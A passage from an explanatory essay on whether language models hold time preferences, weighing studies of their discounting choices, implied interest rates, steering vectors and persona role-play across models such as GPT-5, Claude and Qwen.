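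How researchers derive the vector also matters. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) compares two approaches for risk. The first measures how the model chooses between gambles, then finds the internal activity that matches those choices. The second contrasts words about risk with words about safety. For time preference, the first approach would start from the sums at which a model switches between taking money now and waiting for it. That is closer to what the questionnaire measures than a contrast between short-term and long-term language would be.

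Training can also change a preference-like pattern. Buchanan and Foster retrained a model toward chosen levels of risk tolerance, and its choices matched them closely. A low k could therefore be a product of how a developer trained the model to answer financial questions. This doesn't show that such preferences are fake, since people's preferences also depend on their upbringing.

### Which readings survive

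The evidence is strongest against simple surface rules, but only for some models. In the tests by Fish and colleagues, GPT-5's implied interest rate stayed between 4.7% and 5.4% for delays from one month to five years. A model that waited for any sum at least 5% larger would have had an implied rate of about 59% at one month and 1% at five years. Claude 4.5 Opus was almost as steady, so rules that consider only the ratio of the two sums or only the delay don't explain either model's answers. Such rules could still explain the Kirby scores of Claude and Gemini, because the Kirby items don't separate the rules. Without a deadline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between investments largely by position.

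The simplest explanation for the answers of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus is that they computed interest. Both could also apply a stated rate almost perfectly. That doesn't explain the answers of Qwen3-4B, which chose $31 today over $620 in a week and, in *Sparks of Rationality*, didn't respond consistently to the premium for waiting.

Fish and colleagues asked the model to choose for a user, so their results can't distinguish computing interest from giving advice. The late-fee example above would be an easy way to tell them apart. The results also can't rule out a time preference that the model imposes on its users, but they can be explained without one.

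Several models discounted much less steeply than Kirby's human controls, so they weren't faithfully portraying those controls, though they could have been portraying a prudent saver. The Qwen tests used personas, so role-play is the most natural interpretation of those results, even though the portrayal was erratic.

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that models can answer as people would. The researchers asked GPT-5.4 and a broad sample of Americans which of two life stories they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. A model can do this by giving the most common answer. If 70% of people prefer one life, always choosing it matches a random person 70% of the time, while two random people agree only 58% of the time. GPT-5.4 won't live either life,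 so its answers are easier to read as predictions about people than as wishes of its own.

A model may still have a time preference of its own, but the evidence rules out some versions of this. Qwen3-4B's switch points were too scattered to fit a single discount rate. Mistral Small 3.1, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 don't have one rate that applies to both wages and asset sales. GPT-5's and Claude 4.5 Opus's choices are consistent enough, at least within one kind of prompt, to count as a preference on the least demanding view of what a preference is. No model in these experiments had to give up anything of its own by waiting, so the results don't show whether that pattern would extend to choices that affect the model itself.
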